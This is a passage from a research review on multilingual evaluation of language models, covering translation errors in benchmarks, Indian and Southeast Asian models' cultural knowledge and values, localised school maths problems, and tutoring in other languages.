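Errors in translating a test from English can lower a model's score considerably. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) studied machine-translated tests in European languages. Models were 6 to 8 percentage points less likely to answer a question correctly when its translation contained an error, even after controlling for whether they could answer the English original. By one count, 63% of the translated answers analysed were to questions with an error, which puts the overall loss at about 4.3 points. For a question that a model has an even chance of answering correctly, that is about 0.17 on the ability scale, or a fifth of the average proficiency gap. The loss may well be larger in languages that translation programs handle badly.

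In maths, translation errors and inconsistent answer extraction may explain most of the gap between languages. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, found several translation errors in MGSM, a widely used set of translated maths problems. They also found that researchers had no standard way of extracting the final answer from a model's response. When they corrected both problems, the gap mostly disappeared.

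Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested the assumption that questions are equally difficult in every language, using models with fewer than 20 billion weights. In a sample from the same translated MMLU, about 32% of the questions were significantly easier or harder in another language than in English, after allowing for the overall difference between the languages. The figure was 69% for Swahili. Because the shifts go in both directions, they should partly cancel out over 2,058 questions, but less so over the 73 Japanese or 75 Polish questions about local culture.

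Guessing could also inflate the result. In the formula, a weak model's chance of a correct answer can fall towards zero, but with four options it can't fall much below 25%. Suppose that switching languages lowers a model's ability by exactly one unit on both sets, and that the model guesses whenever it can't otherwise answer. If its chance of answering correctly without guessing falls from 73% to 50% on the easier set, its score falls from 80% to 63%. If that chance falls from 27% to 12% on the harder set, the score falls only from 45% to 34%. A formula that ignores guessing would give drops of about 0.86 and 0.47 units, and so a knowledge gap of 0.4 that doesn't exist. This would matter if the culture-specific questions were the harder set, and mostly for the weaker models.

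#### Tests with one direction of translation

BertaQA and INCLUDE-2.0 provide a better check, because all their questions were written in the local language and then translated into English. If translation lowers scores by about the same amount on local and general questions, its effect can be removed by subtracting the gap between local-language and English scores on one type of question from the gap on the other.

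The table shows the same subtraction for their published scores, with each score *p* converted to the ability scale by ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). This shortcut is reasonable because Zhang and colleagues found that their ability estimates followed plain accuracy almost exactly. The results are rough, and probably somewhat low, because averaging over easy and hard questions shrinks the gaps. For INCLUDE-2.0, the local questions are those about facts found mainly in local sources.

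| Test and model | General questions, local language minus English (points) | Local questions, local language minus English (points) | Rough knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BertaQA, average of 23 models | −14.4 | −5.6 | 0.5 |
| BertaQA, GPT-4 Turbo | −2.5 | −2.7 | 0.2 |
| BertaQA, Claude 3 Opus | −1.0 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| INCLUDE-2.0, Llama 3.1 70B | −10.1 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| INCLUDE-2.0, Gemini 3.5 Flash | +5.6 | +11.9 | 0.2 |
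| INCLUDE-2.0, GPT-5.5 | +2.7 | +9.1 | 0.3 |
| INCLUDE-2.0, Claude Opus 4.7 | +1.0 | +6.2 | 0.2 |

All the knowledge gaps are still positive, so the effect is probably real. But they are smaller than the 0.7 to 0.95 in the main study, which suggests that the opposite directions of translation inflated its results. Even these gaps may be overstated. The name of a local dish or custom is harder to translate than a physics term, so local questions may have lost more of their meaning in English.

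In INCLUDE-2.0, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did better in the original language than in English, even on questions with no regional content. GPT-5.5 produced the English versions without a full human check, so errors in them could explain the gap. The models may also have seen some of the exam papers in the original language during training.

### Facts that models miss in both languages

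A positive knowledge gap doesn't show that a model knows much about a region. A model that got 10% of questions about Odisha right in Odia and 5% in English would have a positive gap. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak performance in a local language comes largely from poor proficiency rather than missing knowledge, but their three gaps can't establish this, because a fact that a model lacks in both languages doesn't appear in any of them.

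Romanou and colleagues found that on 13.6% of the questions about regional facts in INCLUDE-2.0, the 23 models as a group did no better than guessing in either language. The share exceeded 30% in a few countries, and among countries with many questions it was highest in Ghana and Nigeria. Some of these questions may have been faulty, but missing knowledge is the most likely explanation for most of them.

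Models answered some questions correctly in English but incorrectly in the original language. These errors were nearly as common among questions with no regional content as among regional ones, with a difference of at most 5.8 points. So when a model gets a local fact right in English but wrong in the local language, the cause is mostly a general weakness in that language.

A model may get a fact wrong because it never learnt it or because it can't recall what it has stored. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) cites research that separated these two problems and found recall to be the bottleneck. It also cites a study of models during pretraining, which found that whether a model learnt a fact in a language depended mainly on how often the fact appeared in that language. More text in the local language should therefore help with both problems.

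### Where localisation effort should go

A developer can start by asking a model a few hundred local exam questions in English and the local language, with a native speaker checking the translations. If the model often succeeds only in English, it needs better proficiency in the local language. If it fails in both, it needs the facts, from further training or from a textbook. If it succeeds only in the local language, translating pupils' questions into English would make its answers worse. The questions should come from local sources. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) found that a translated MMLU ranked models much as local exams did where the content overlapped, but predicted much less well how well they knew facts about Sweden.

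For a strong commercial model and a widely written language, the best default is to ask in the local language. These models perform almost as well in it, and they often recall local facts better. The remaining errors on local questions are more likely to come from missing facts, so a good search of local textbooks would probably help more than further language training.

Small open models first need better proficiency in languages such as Telugu and Nepali. Given the gaps that Zhang and colleagues report, a model that answers half of a set of science questions correctly in English would answer about a quarter correctly in the local language. Translation errors may exaggerate that loss, but the loss affects every subject, whereas missing local facts mainly affect history, civics and literature. Until proficiency improves, translating the farmer's rice question into English could help a lot.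 Translating the question about Raja would help much less, perhaps raising accuracy from 43% to 50%, and errors in translating the answer back could easily cancel that gain.

A model given a textbook page still needs to be proficient in the language. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) tested five models on questions about material they were given. All five did worse in other languages than in English, and the gap tended to be larger for languages with fewer digital resources.

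## Does training on a regional language teach a model local customs and values?

Training on a regional language can teach a model local customs if the text describes them, but it doesn't reliably bring the model closer to local values. In one study, six models built for India were no better overall than global models on Indian customs and opinions, and some did worse on knowledge of Indian life than the models they were adapted from.

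Customs are what people do, such as leaving the soil alone during Raja, while values are what they think is right or important, such as how far a daughter should defer to her parents. Language is an imperfect guide to either. *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that English speakers don't share a single set of values, and that one culture can use several languages.

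### How researchers measure customs and values

The World Values Survey asks representative samples in about 120 countries questions such as how important God is in their lives. Researchers put the same questions to a model and compare its answers with people's. Ten of the questions place each country on a "cultural map" with two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival (a concern with security) to self-expression.

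Surveys have the best human samples, but people's general attitudes only weakly predict what they favour in a particular situation. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore filled in a values questionnaire, then ranked the values that mattered in specific situations from family life, work and politics. Their questionnaire answers correctly predicted which of two values they would rank higher about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model sorted the ranked values into the questionnaire's categories, so sorting errors may explain some of the mismatch. But people's priorities did change with the topic. They gave conformity more weight than self-direction in questions about law and rights, but only a third as much weight as self-direction in questions about their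 own life choices.

Norm tests measure how well a model can tell whether behaviour is acceptable in a given country. One question in a test called NormAd is whether it was acceptable for Sarah to eat with her left hand at a friend's home in India. Such questions are closer to what a pupil might ask, but the test allows only one right answer to each, so it can't show where people disagree.

Questions about everyday life, such as which god Hindus worship in the form of a monkey, test knowledge. A model can correctly answer "Hanuman" and still describe the worship in a way that offends believers.

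A model's survey answers also vary with the wording. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put the ten map questions to twelve models in English, with different random seeds and prompts, and calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across seeds + spread across wordings) / spread between models

For 42% of the model-question pairs that could be measured, the noise was larger than the differences between models. Changing the tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries. Models' rankings seem steadier than their positions. *GYROval* (2026) found that models kept their order across roles, topics and languages even when their scores moved by more than a fifth of the scale. It is therefore safer to compare a regional model with its base than to claim that it is close to a particular country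 on the map.

### Differences within a country

Most of these tests treat a country as one culture. For *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) asked five people from each of five regions of India 611 questions about everyday life. A region had an agreed answer if at least four of its five people gave the same one. Every region had an agreed answer to 132 of the questions, but the answer was the same in all five regions for only 39.4% of those.

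Five people can't represent a region, and the matching rule was so strict that "silk" and "silk and cotton" counted as different answers. But some differences were clearly real. When asked about games at harvest festivals, people in the south named jallikattu, a bull-taming sport, while people in central India named kite flying.

Eight global models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave fully correct answers to only 13% to 21% of questions that named a region, though most other answers were partly correct. When questions didn't name a region, the models favoured practices from North and Central India over those from the east and west. Odisha is in the east, so a model that seems to know Indian festivals may still know little about Odisha's festival of Raja.

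Yao and colleagues found that age, sex and ethnic groups within a culture differed nearly as much as whole cultures did (0.306 against 0.354 on their measure).

### What six Indian models learnt

In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2026) compared six Indian models with six global ones. The Indian models, which have 7 to 24 billion weights, were Sarvam-M, Krutrim-2, Nanda, Aryabhatta, Airavata and Gajendra. The global models were GPT-4o, Aya, Gemma, Mistral and two versions of Llama.

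The tests included the map questions and 94 questions on which Indian and American opinion differs, taken from the Pew Research Center's international surveys. Nationally representative samples had answered both sets. The tests also included 46 questions about everyday life in India, each checked by five people who knew the culture, and 29 about Indian etiquette, based on interviews with community members.

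The table compares four of the Indian models with the models they were adapted from. A similarity of 1 means that a model's answers are distributed across the options exactly as the population's are.

| Base → Indian model | Everyday life in India (%) | Indian etiquette (%) | Similarity to Indian opinion | Similarity to US opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.1 24B → Sarvam-M | 81 → 79 | 61 → 35 | 0.33 → 0.44 | 0.43 → 0.55 |
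| Gemma 7B → Aryabhatta | 50 → 53 | 48 → 38 | 0.23 → 0.59 | 0.34 → 0.57 |
| Llama 2 7B → Airavata | 57 → 52 | 36 → 36 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.51 → 0.59 |
| Llama 2 7B → Gajendra | 57 → 45 | 36 → 37 | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.51 → 0.61 |

The extra training did not reliably add knowledge of Indian life. With 46 questions, a two-point change is about one question, so small changes mean little. Sarvam-M's fall on etiquette is much larger, and guessing would have scored 33%. When the question included the rule, such as that people avoid eating with the left hand, Sarvam-M scored 64% and Mistral 78%. This suggests Sarvam-M became worse at applying a norm as well as at recalling it.

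#### Opinions

To see which country a model leans towards, Agarwal and colleagues calculated

lean = (similarity to India − similarity to US) / (1 − similarity between India and US)

A score of 1 means full agreement with Indians, and −1 means full agreement with Americans. The two countries' answers had an average similarity of 0.48. Sarvam-M's average similarity was 0.44 to Indians' answers and 0.55 to Americans', which gives a score of (0.44 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.48) = −0.21. The paper calculates the score for each question before averaging, and reports a lean of 22% towards the United States. No Indian model leaned significantly towards India when asked in English without further instructions. On one question, 53% of Indians said that military rule would be a very good or somewhat good way to govern, compared with 17% of Americans. Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98%.

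All four Indian models in the table ended up closer to Indian opinion than their base models were, an improvement this measure does not show. But they also moved closer to American opinion. They may simply have spread their answers over more options, which would make them resemble any divided population a little more.

The paper also claims that an American is a better guide to Indian values than any of the Indian models. This is true only on the cultural map, where a change of tone alone can move a model a long way. On the Pew questions, four of the six models were closer to Indian opinion than Americans were.

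Prompts made little difference. Telling the models to answer as an average person in India moved the global models about 20% closer to India on the map and the Indian models only 6% closer.

#### Suggestions for writers

The researchers also had 115 Indians write an email asking their boss for a holiday and short essays about a favourite food, festival and public figure. Some wrote unaided, while others received suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M as they typed.

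For foods and public figures, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions, such as pizza and Oprah Winfrey, were not Indian. For festivals, it usually suggested Diwali where GPT-4o suggested Christmas, but it also proposed a barbecue for India's Independence Day. Essays written with Sarvam-M were only slightly more similar to essays Indians wrote unaided than those written with GPT-4o were (0.575 against 0.559). When the prompt identified the writer as Indian, all of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were Indian, but its descriptions remained generic, such as "vibrant and joyful" festivals.

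### Is translated training data to blame?

Agarwal and colleagues blame a shortage of text that reflects Indian life. They argue that most pretraining text comes from Western internet users, and that a small amount of instruction data in Indian languages can't outweigh it, especially if that data is translated. This explanation fits Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra well. Their developers machine-translated English instruction sets into Indian languages and added little original Hindi, such as about 6,000 how-to articles.

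Krutrim-2 fits this explanation less well. An Indian company seems to have pretrained it from scratch, yet its answers leaned towards American opinion. So did those of Aya, a global model with a large multilingual training set. Krutrim-2 doesn't disprove the explanation, because a model pretrained in India may still have learnt mostly from English. But the study never varied the training data while keeping everything else the same, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

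The Basque model Latxa learnt local facts from original Basque text, which supports the explanation as far as knowledge is concerned. Gnani.AI's training, however, brought no such gain on Indian culture. Later training may also contain too little about culture. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) cites research showing that explicit cultural content becomes much scarcer after pretraining. Even after fine-tuning aimed at culture, a model in *The Culture Funnel* (2026) scored 0.67 on everyday life in the United States and 0.34 on everyday life in Assam, in north-east India.

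Values may depend more on the developer's choices than on the language of the text. According to *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026), the Chinese developers of DeepSeek-V2 removed training data that reflected specifically American views, and the model then did worse on tests of alignment with American values. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found that American and Chinese models reflected the values of the countries where they were built, and that the language of the prompt generally made no significant difference. However, Nguyen and Ahmad found that Chinese models fell on the self-expression half of the map, as Western ones did, so the influence of a model's origin depends on the test.

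Asking a model questions in the local language can even make its answers reflect local values less. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested 26 models on Middle Eastern values, and nearly all did worse in Arabic, Persian or Turkish than in English, including the models specialised in Arabic. Weak proficiency in these languages could explain the result just as well as foreign values could.

### Regional adaptation in Southeast Asia

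In *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model*, Cahyawijaya, Limkonchotiwat and colleagues (2026) had more success with three systems that work with images: an image generator, a model that matches pictures with text, and Gemma 3 27B, which can answer questions about pictures.

The team trained the models on images and descriptions from Southeast Asia, together with English instruction data translated into the region's languages. They then merged each adapted model with the original. They report that cultural relevance rose by 5–15% while the models kept over 98% of their general performance. These percentage gains are relative, so the rise in Gemma's regional average from 56.3 to 63.8 counts as 13%.

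| Version of Gemma 3 | SEA-VQA (regional images) | WorldCuisines (regional food) | CVQA (regional questions) | Regional average | Global average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.0 | 60.1 | 67.8 | 56.3 | 63.5 |
| Merged, 10% adapted weights | 61.7 | 60.2 | 69.5 | 63.8 | 64.4 |
| Adapted, not merged | 41.9 | 48.6 | 36.2 | 42.2 | 42.1 |

Nearly all of the gain came from one test, SEA-VQA. The merged model scored 20 points higher on it than either of the models it came from, which is odd. The adapted model may have learnt about the region but become worse at answering questions, and merging may have restored that ability. Or the merged model may just have handled the test's format better.

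Native speakers' ratings changed less. They rose from 2.09 to 2.22 on Southeast Asian material but fell about 5% on global material, from 2.54 to 2.42, so the 98% figure applies only to the automatic tests.

These results are compatible with the Indian ones, because the Southeast Asian tests cover things such as local dishes and landmarks, which a model can learn to recognise without its values changing. The Indian models also did badly on knowledge questions, but much of their instruction data was translated from English, whereas the Southeast Asian team added material about the region. Merging also protected Gemma's existing abilities. Without it, the adapted Gemma lost 14 points on the regional average, so regional data alone was not enough.

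### Training on values directly

Developers can also train a model on what people in a country say they value. *PLURAL* (2026) uses survey responses from 156,658 people in 92 countries. Preference training on its country-specific data improved alignment with five countries more than prompting or other training data did. An earlier project, CultureLLM, started with just 50 World Values Survey questions and generated variations on them to train models for nine cultures. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that these models beat GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro by about 8–9%.

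Training can therefore change a model's values, at least as surveys measure them. But questionnaire answers barely predicted people's priorities in specific situations, so a better survey score may not lead to a better reply to a pupil. *LKValues* (2026) tries to address this problem for Sri Lanka. The researchers used a survey in Sinhala, Tamil and English to choose 40 values, then built training examples and tests around situations where those values matter. They conclude that a model also needs general instruction data in the local language.

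### History, literature and civics

None of these studies tested teaching materials. The Indian essays are the closest evidence, and they suggest that a model told to write for Indian pupils might mention Diwali but describe it in phrases that would suit any festival. For literature or local history, a teacher would probably get better material by giving the model a local author's text or a textbook chapter to work from.

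In civics, matching national opinion may be the wrong goal. A model that matched Indian survey answers would often give favorable answers about military rule, but a civics teacher would probably want it to explain the constitution and the arguments for elected government. Where people in the country disagree, the model should describe the disagreement.

National materials may also need checking region by region. Madhusudan and colleagues found that all five Indian regions agreed on only 13.8% of the education questions and 1.8% of those about festivals and rituals, though these figures include questions on which some regions had no agreed answer. A teacher in Odisha is better placed than a national reviewer to notice that a lesson on Indian farming festivals has left out Raja.

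## Does it help to put local names and places into school problems?

Pupils tend to be more interested in maths problems that fit their lives, but swapping in familiar names and places rarely improves their results. Today's large models solve localised problems about as well as translated ones. They are less reliable at writing localised problems than at solving them, and their mistakes are easy to miss because each problem looks plausible by itself.

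### One problem in three versions

*Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (Abo Mokh, Lynn and colleagues, 2026) includes an egg-farm problem that shows the difference between translating and localising. The second and third versions are in Egyptian Arabic, but the table gives them in English.

| Version | Problem |
|---|---|
| English original | Lloyd runs an egg farm in Toulouse. His hens lay 252 eggs a day, and he sells them at 5 dollars a dozen. How much does he earn in a week? |
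| Plain translation | The same problem in Arabic, still with Lloyd, Toulouse and dollars |
| Localised version | Metwally runs an egg farm in Cairo. His hens lay ٢٥٢ eggs a day, and he sells them at ٥ pounds a dozen. How much does he earn in a week? |

The answer is 735 each time, because 252 eggs make 21 dozen and 21 × 5 × 7 = 735. The localised version changes the name, the place, the currency and the style of the digits. A problem about bagels would also need a different food.

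The price no longer makes sense, though. The team kept the number 5 in every country, which keeps the arithmetic the same. But five Jordanian dinars are worth about seven US dollars, while five Egyptian pounds are worth only about ten cents, so Metwally sells 1,764 eggs a week for roughly 15 dollars. Similarly, in a Swahili example in *Bridging the Culture Gap* (Azime, Belay and colleagues, 2025), a loan of 100 dollars becomes one of 100 shillings, which is less than a dollar in Kenya. Converting the egg price at the exchange rate would raise it to about 250 pounds a dozen and the answer to 36,750. The arithmetic would be harder, and the price still might not match what eggs cost in Cairo. Someone who knows local prices has to choose a number that is realistic and suits the class.

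Automatic replacement causes other errors too. Abo Mokh and colleagues' script was written for names that appear only once, so it made mistakes when a problem repeated one. Azime and colleagues' program sometimes labelled an organisation, such as "Dr. Wertz's School", as a person. Festivals are even harder to replace because the activities have to change along with the name. *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (Suchdev and Lovato, 2026) describes models that turned an Easter egg hunt into an egg-finding competition at Eid, a Muslim festival with no such tradition.

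### Do models solve localised problems as well?

Textbooks across the Arab world use standard Arabic, but teachers often explain them in dialect. Abo Mokh and colleagues therefore tested 11 models in standard Arabic and in the Egyptian, Emirati, Jordanian, Moroccan and Saudi dialects. They took 250 school problems from a corrected version of MGSM, a translated maths test, and hired professional translators. Native speakers then made major corrections to half of the standard Arabic translations, mostly because translators had misunderstood English phrases for mathematical relationships. The team localised the corrected translations and compared each model's scores before and after localisation.

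The table shows averages over all six varieties for seven of the models, with the Egyptian results alongside.

| Model | All varieties, translated (%) | All varieties, localised (%) | Egyptian, translated (%) | Egyptian, localised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas-Chat 2B | 25.1 | 19.9 | 22.8 | 13.2 |
| Nile-Chat 4B | 32.8 | 27.9 | 35.2 | 32.4 |
| Jais 2 8B | 65.7 | 60.7 | 66.4 | 53.2 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 65.8 | 64.7 | 66.8 | 69.2 |
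| Gemma 4 26B | 85.8 | 85.6 | 88.0 | 87.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 87.2 | 87.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.1 | 89.7 | 89.2 | 90.0 |
| Average of all 11 | 65.5 | 63.4 | 66.1 | 62.8 |

Average scores fell most in standard Arabic and Egyptian Arabic, by 3.3 points in each. The large flagship models showed no significant change, while some small models built for Arabic had large drops. Model size doesn't fully explain this difference, because Jais 2 8B, an Arabic model, lost 5 points on the localised problems, while Gemma 4 2B, a global one, lost about 1, though the two had scored the same on the translated problems.

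Changing the digits may have contributed to the drop. The localised standard Arabic version of the egg problem kept Toulouse and dollars and changed only the name and the digits, yet standard Arabic had one of the largest drops. Moroccan, the one dialect that kept the digits 0 to 9, fell by only half a point. However, when the team tried each kind of replacement separately, scores changed only slightly. In the wrong answers they read in Emirati and Jordanian, the most common fault was misunderstanding a percentage or a phrase such as "double", rather than confusion over a local name.

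#### Different questions missed

A model's average score can stay the same even when the problems it gets right change. Across three Gemma 4 models, 8.8% of the problems flipped between right and wrong when the details became local. For Gemma 4 26B, the share was 5.6%, or 67 of 1,194 pairs. Its score on these pairs fell by only 0.3 points, so it lost about 35 correct answers and gained about 32.

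Some flips would happen anyway, because a model's answers vary between runs. Abo Mokh and colleagues ran the problems several times to check this. Localisation caused more flips than repetition did in 13 of 18 combinations of model and language variety, and fewer in four.

They also copied the models' internal values at the changed words from one version of a problem into the other. On problems that had flipped, the models got 54.7% right, compared with 35.7% when the values came from an unrelated part of the text. But values from the changed words of a different problem worked almost as well, at 52.3%. The words that localisation changes seem to affect the answer, but the particular name or currency may not matter much.

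#### Low-resource languages

Azime and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 18 languages, most of them African. A language model picked out names, organisations and currencies, and a program then replaced them with local ones that volunteers had collected. All but one of the models did better on the translated problems than on the localised ones. GPT-4o-mini's score fell by as much as 9%, while Gemma 2 27B's changed less. The models are old, and the prompts made them answer without writing out any steps, which makes mistakes more likely.

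Unfamiliar names seem to be only part of the problem. When researchers put the same local details into the English versions, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B scored higher than on the originals. *Lost in Cultural Translation* (Karim, Karim and colleagues, 2025) also kept the problems in English but changed their cultural setting. Most models' scores fell by 1–3%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by only 0.3%.

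Azime and colleagues then trained two small models on localised examples to see if this closed the gap. After this training, Gemma 2 9B did better on localised problems than on translated ones in 15 of 17 languages, compared with five after training on translated examples. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were ten and six. Nearly all the differences were under two percentage points, or five problems in 250, and the amount of training data varied by language. The measure would also improve if a model got worse at the translated problems. A developer who wants a small model for a school should test it on localised problems before paying for this kind of training.

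### Do models write good local versions?

Suchdev and Lovato asked Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to adapt 60 English problems for pupils in India (in Bengali, Hindi and Punjabi), Pakistan (in Sindhi and Urdu) and Italy (in Italian and Sicilian). They told each model that it was a primary-school maths teacher in the country and asked it to translate the problem and fit it to the pupils' culture, but didn't say what to change.

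This produced 1,260 problems containing 6,489 details to compare, such as names, foods and places. The researchers recorded whether the model had kept each detail, replaced it with a local equivalent, made it vaguer, turned it into something else or dropped it. A second person coded a sample of 966 and agreed on 91%.

#### Narrower variety

The researchers measured variety with entropy, which is higher when a set contains many different items used about equally often:

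entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is each item's share of the set. Eight names used equally often give 3 bits of entropy, and two give 1 bit. Entropy fell in all 21 combinations of language and model, by 0.21 bits on average. It hardly changed in most categories, but for personal names it fell by 2.64 bits, which is equivalent to having about one-sixth as many equally common names.

Some of this narrowing may be harmless. Currency words also became less varied in Urdu and Sindhi, perhaps only because several ways of writing dollars and cents had all become rupees. The researchers compared foods and other items after Google had translated them back into English, which may have merged different local words. Translation is less likely to have merged names. Each request contained a single problem, so a model had no record of the names it had already used. A teacher could probably avoid much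 of the repetition by supplying a list of names.

The three models treated a detail in the same way 62.5% of the time, but chose the same replacement only 33.5% of the time. In Italian, for example, "Sarah" might become Giulia, Sofia or Chiara. All three names are fine, so this disagreement isn't a fault in itself, but a school that changes models could find that its problems give a rather different picture of Italy.

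#### The wrong country and the wrong details

The Bengali versions contained a clearer error. The prompt specified India, but 77 of 101 references to money used the taka, the currency of Bangladesh. The Hindi versions always used Indian rupees. One Bengali version also replaced a Western song with Bangladesh's national anthem. Bengali is a major language in both countries, and the language of the problems seems to have affected the output more than the instruction did.

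The models mostly changed surface details. In one Sicilian problem, they changed Sharon to Carmela and her dollars to euros, but the tooth fairy still brought the money. They kept "third-graders" everywhere, although pupils in Pakistan would say "Class 3". They made the same kind of mistake with the Eid egg hunt, changing the festival's name but not what people do there.

The researchers recorded what changed but did not judge whether it was appropriate, so the audit can't show how many problems were good enough to use. Neither of the people who coded the details knew Bengali, Italian or Sicilian, though they consulted colleagues about difficult cases. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones or a more detailed prompt might do better.

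#### Checking for realism

Models make similar mistakes when they adapt problems to pupils' hobbies. *‘Personalized’ Learning in Math Has Proved Elusive and Overhyped* (Klein, 2026) gives examples such as a concert at an impossible 400 decibels and a crowd of nine for the pop star Olivia Rodrigo. In *A Multi-Agent Approach to Validate and Refine LLM-Generated Personalized Math Problems* (Ikram, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a model rewrote 600 homework problems around 20 interests. The most common failures were unrealistic details and situations that didn't match pupils' experience. Automatic checks for these and other faults, followed by one round of revision, removed many of them.

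Adapting problems still requires a source of local knowledge. In *Should there be a teacher in-the-loop?*, Walkington, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied seven American teachers who used ChatGPT to adapt problems for 521 pupils. The teachers wrote further prompts to correct unrealistic or inappropriate details. They tended to choose broad topics that would suit the whole class, while pupils often preferred specific references.

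### Do pupils do better on familiar problems?

A familiar setting might help because pupils can put less effort into picturing the situation and more into the maths. It might also keep them interested for longer. Most trials have matched problems to pupils' hobbies rather than to their region, so they give only indirect evidence about local names.

#### A local curriculum in Alaska

The largest gains come from a randomised trial in Alaska, reported in *The Potential of a Culturally Based Supplemental Mathematics Curriculum* (Kisker, Lipka and colleagues, 2012). Second-graders gained 0.82 standard deviations with "Picking Berries", a unit on measuring, and 0.39 with "Going to Egg Island", a unit on place value. A standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores normally spread, and a gain of 0.39 would lift a pupil from the middle of the range to about the 65th percentile.

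The gains can't all be credited to familiar settings, because the programme also trained the teachers and used different teaching methods, and the trial tested everything together. Alaska Native pupils gained more than others from the first unit (1.00 SD) but slightly less from the second (0.33 SD). If familiarity were the main cause, they should have gained more from both. The trial shows that a curriculum built around local life can work well, but not that adding local names to an ordinary worksheet would help.

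#### Swapping words

Trials that changed only the wording of problems have mostly found little effect. In *Impact of Personalization of Mathematical Word Problems on Student Performance*, Bates and Wiest (2004) gave fourth-graders textbook problems both as printed and rewritten around each pupil's interests. In *Personalizing Algebra to Students’ Individual Interests in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Walkington and Bernacki (2018) list this trial among several with little effect, though a few from the 1990s were positive. They also cite a study in which seventh-graders found a problem about the diagonal of the singer Selena Gomez's closet more interesting but solved such problems no better.

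#### Using numbers that pupils already think about

Results have been better when the problems reflect how pupils use numbers in their own lives. Walkington and Sherman (2012) first reported a trial, with 145 American algebra pupils, of tutoring software that adapted problems to interests such as sport and games. According to EdSurge's *Can Interest-Based Personalization Deliver Better Learning Outcomes?* (2013), half of the pupils got adapted problems in one of the course's ten units, with the mathematical structure unchanged. Those pupils more often wrote the right equation at the first attempt, worked faster and used tricks such as clicking through hints to reach the answer less often.

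Walkington and Bernacki randomly assigned 106 pupils to ordinary problems, or to versions with shallow or deep changes to match their interests. In one ordinary problem, two in every 300 light bulbs were faulty. The shallow version for gamers was about inspecting 300 branches of a video-game shop, and the deep version was about how often a defeated monster leaves a rare treasure. Pupils who already did calculations in their hobbies seemed to benefit most from deep versions, while those who rarely did seemed to benefit most from shallow ones. Each group had about 35 pupils, so this result needs to be replicated before it is used to design a curriculum.

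Letting pupils choose the topic may also help. In *Interest-enhancing approaches to mathematics curriculum design*, Clinton and Walkington (2019) randomly assigned 223 pupils to the original problems or to problems on topics based on a survey, chosen by the pupil or picked at random. They report benefits for pupils who chose their topic, both on the problems and on a later test. Having some control may have helped these pupils as much as the topic did.

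*The Role of Situational Interest in Personalized Learning* (Bernacki and Walkington, 2018) also reports better classroom exam results from adapted algebra problems. But Walkington worked on all four of these more positive studies, so results from independent groups would add a lot to the evidence.

A broader review by Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) combined 34 publications and found a medium-to-large effect on interest. Walkington, Feng and colleagues cite it as evidence that learning improves too. But only six of the review's results, from 375 learners, measured whether people could apply what they had learnt to new problems.

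#### Problems adapted by AI

The evidence is limited and mixed. *Mathematics Teachers Interactions with a Multi-Agent System for Personalized Problem Generation* (2026) describes a study in which primary pupils performed better with problems that a model had adapted for them. In another study, pupils in grades 3 to 5 preferred a model's problems to those written by people, but did no better on them.

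Khan Academy, an American non-profit that offers online lessons, dropped a feature that worked pupils' interests into its AI tutor's explanations. Klein reports that the organisation saw no clear benefit for learning or engagement. The adapted replies also took longer, and use fell sharply when pupils had to wait more than five seconds. The delay could be a bigger problem in languages such as Odia, where replies already take longer because they need more tokens.

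#### Market sums and school sums

A familiar setting doesn't help much if pupils have never done the calculation there. In *Children’s arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (2025), Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues surveyed 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. Nearly all did complex sums well at work. More than a third of these working children could solve an applied market problem that only 1% of the school children tested got right, although the school children did better on simple abstract sums. The children weren't randomly assigned to work or school, so other differences between the two groups may have contributed.

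The school children presumably knew what a market was, but they relied on slow written methods and couldn't combine different operations. Giving the rice farmer an Odia name is therefore unlikely to help a pupil who can't work out three quarters of 240. A teacher in Odisha might do better to build the problem around quantities her pupils measure or pay for, and then teach them to connect those sums with the method in the textbook.

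## How well do models tutor, give feedback and mark in other languages?

Global models tend to tutor and give feedback slightly worse in other languages than in English, and much worse in a few. In the broadest comparison, from 2025, average scores were three to eight points lower than in English in four languages, 16 points lower in Czech and 21 points lower in Telugu. The best models of 2026 are much better at languages such as Swahili, but there is little evidence on how well they teach in them. Models' marks were close to those of human examiners on some Estonian essays and far too high on others.

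### Solving a problem and teaching it

Suppose a pupil says that the farmer in the rice question keeps 180 kilograms. A model that works out the correct answer, 60, would get full marks in an exam. A tutor has to notice that 180 kilograms is what the farmer sold and ask a question that helps the pupil see this without mentioning 60.

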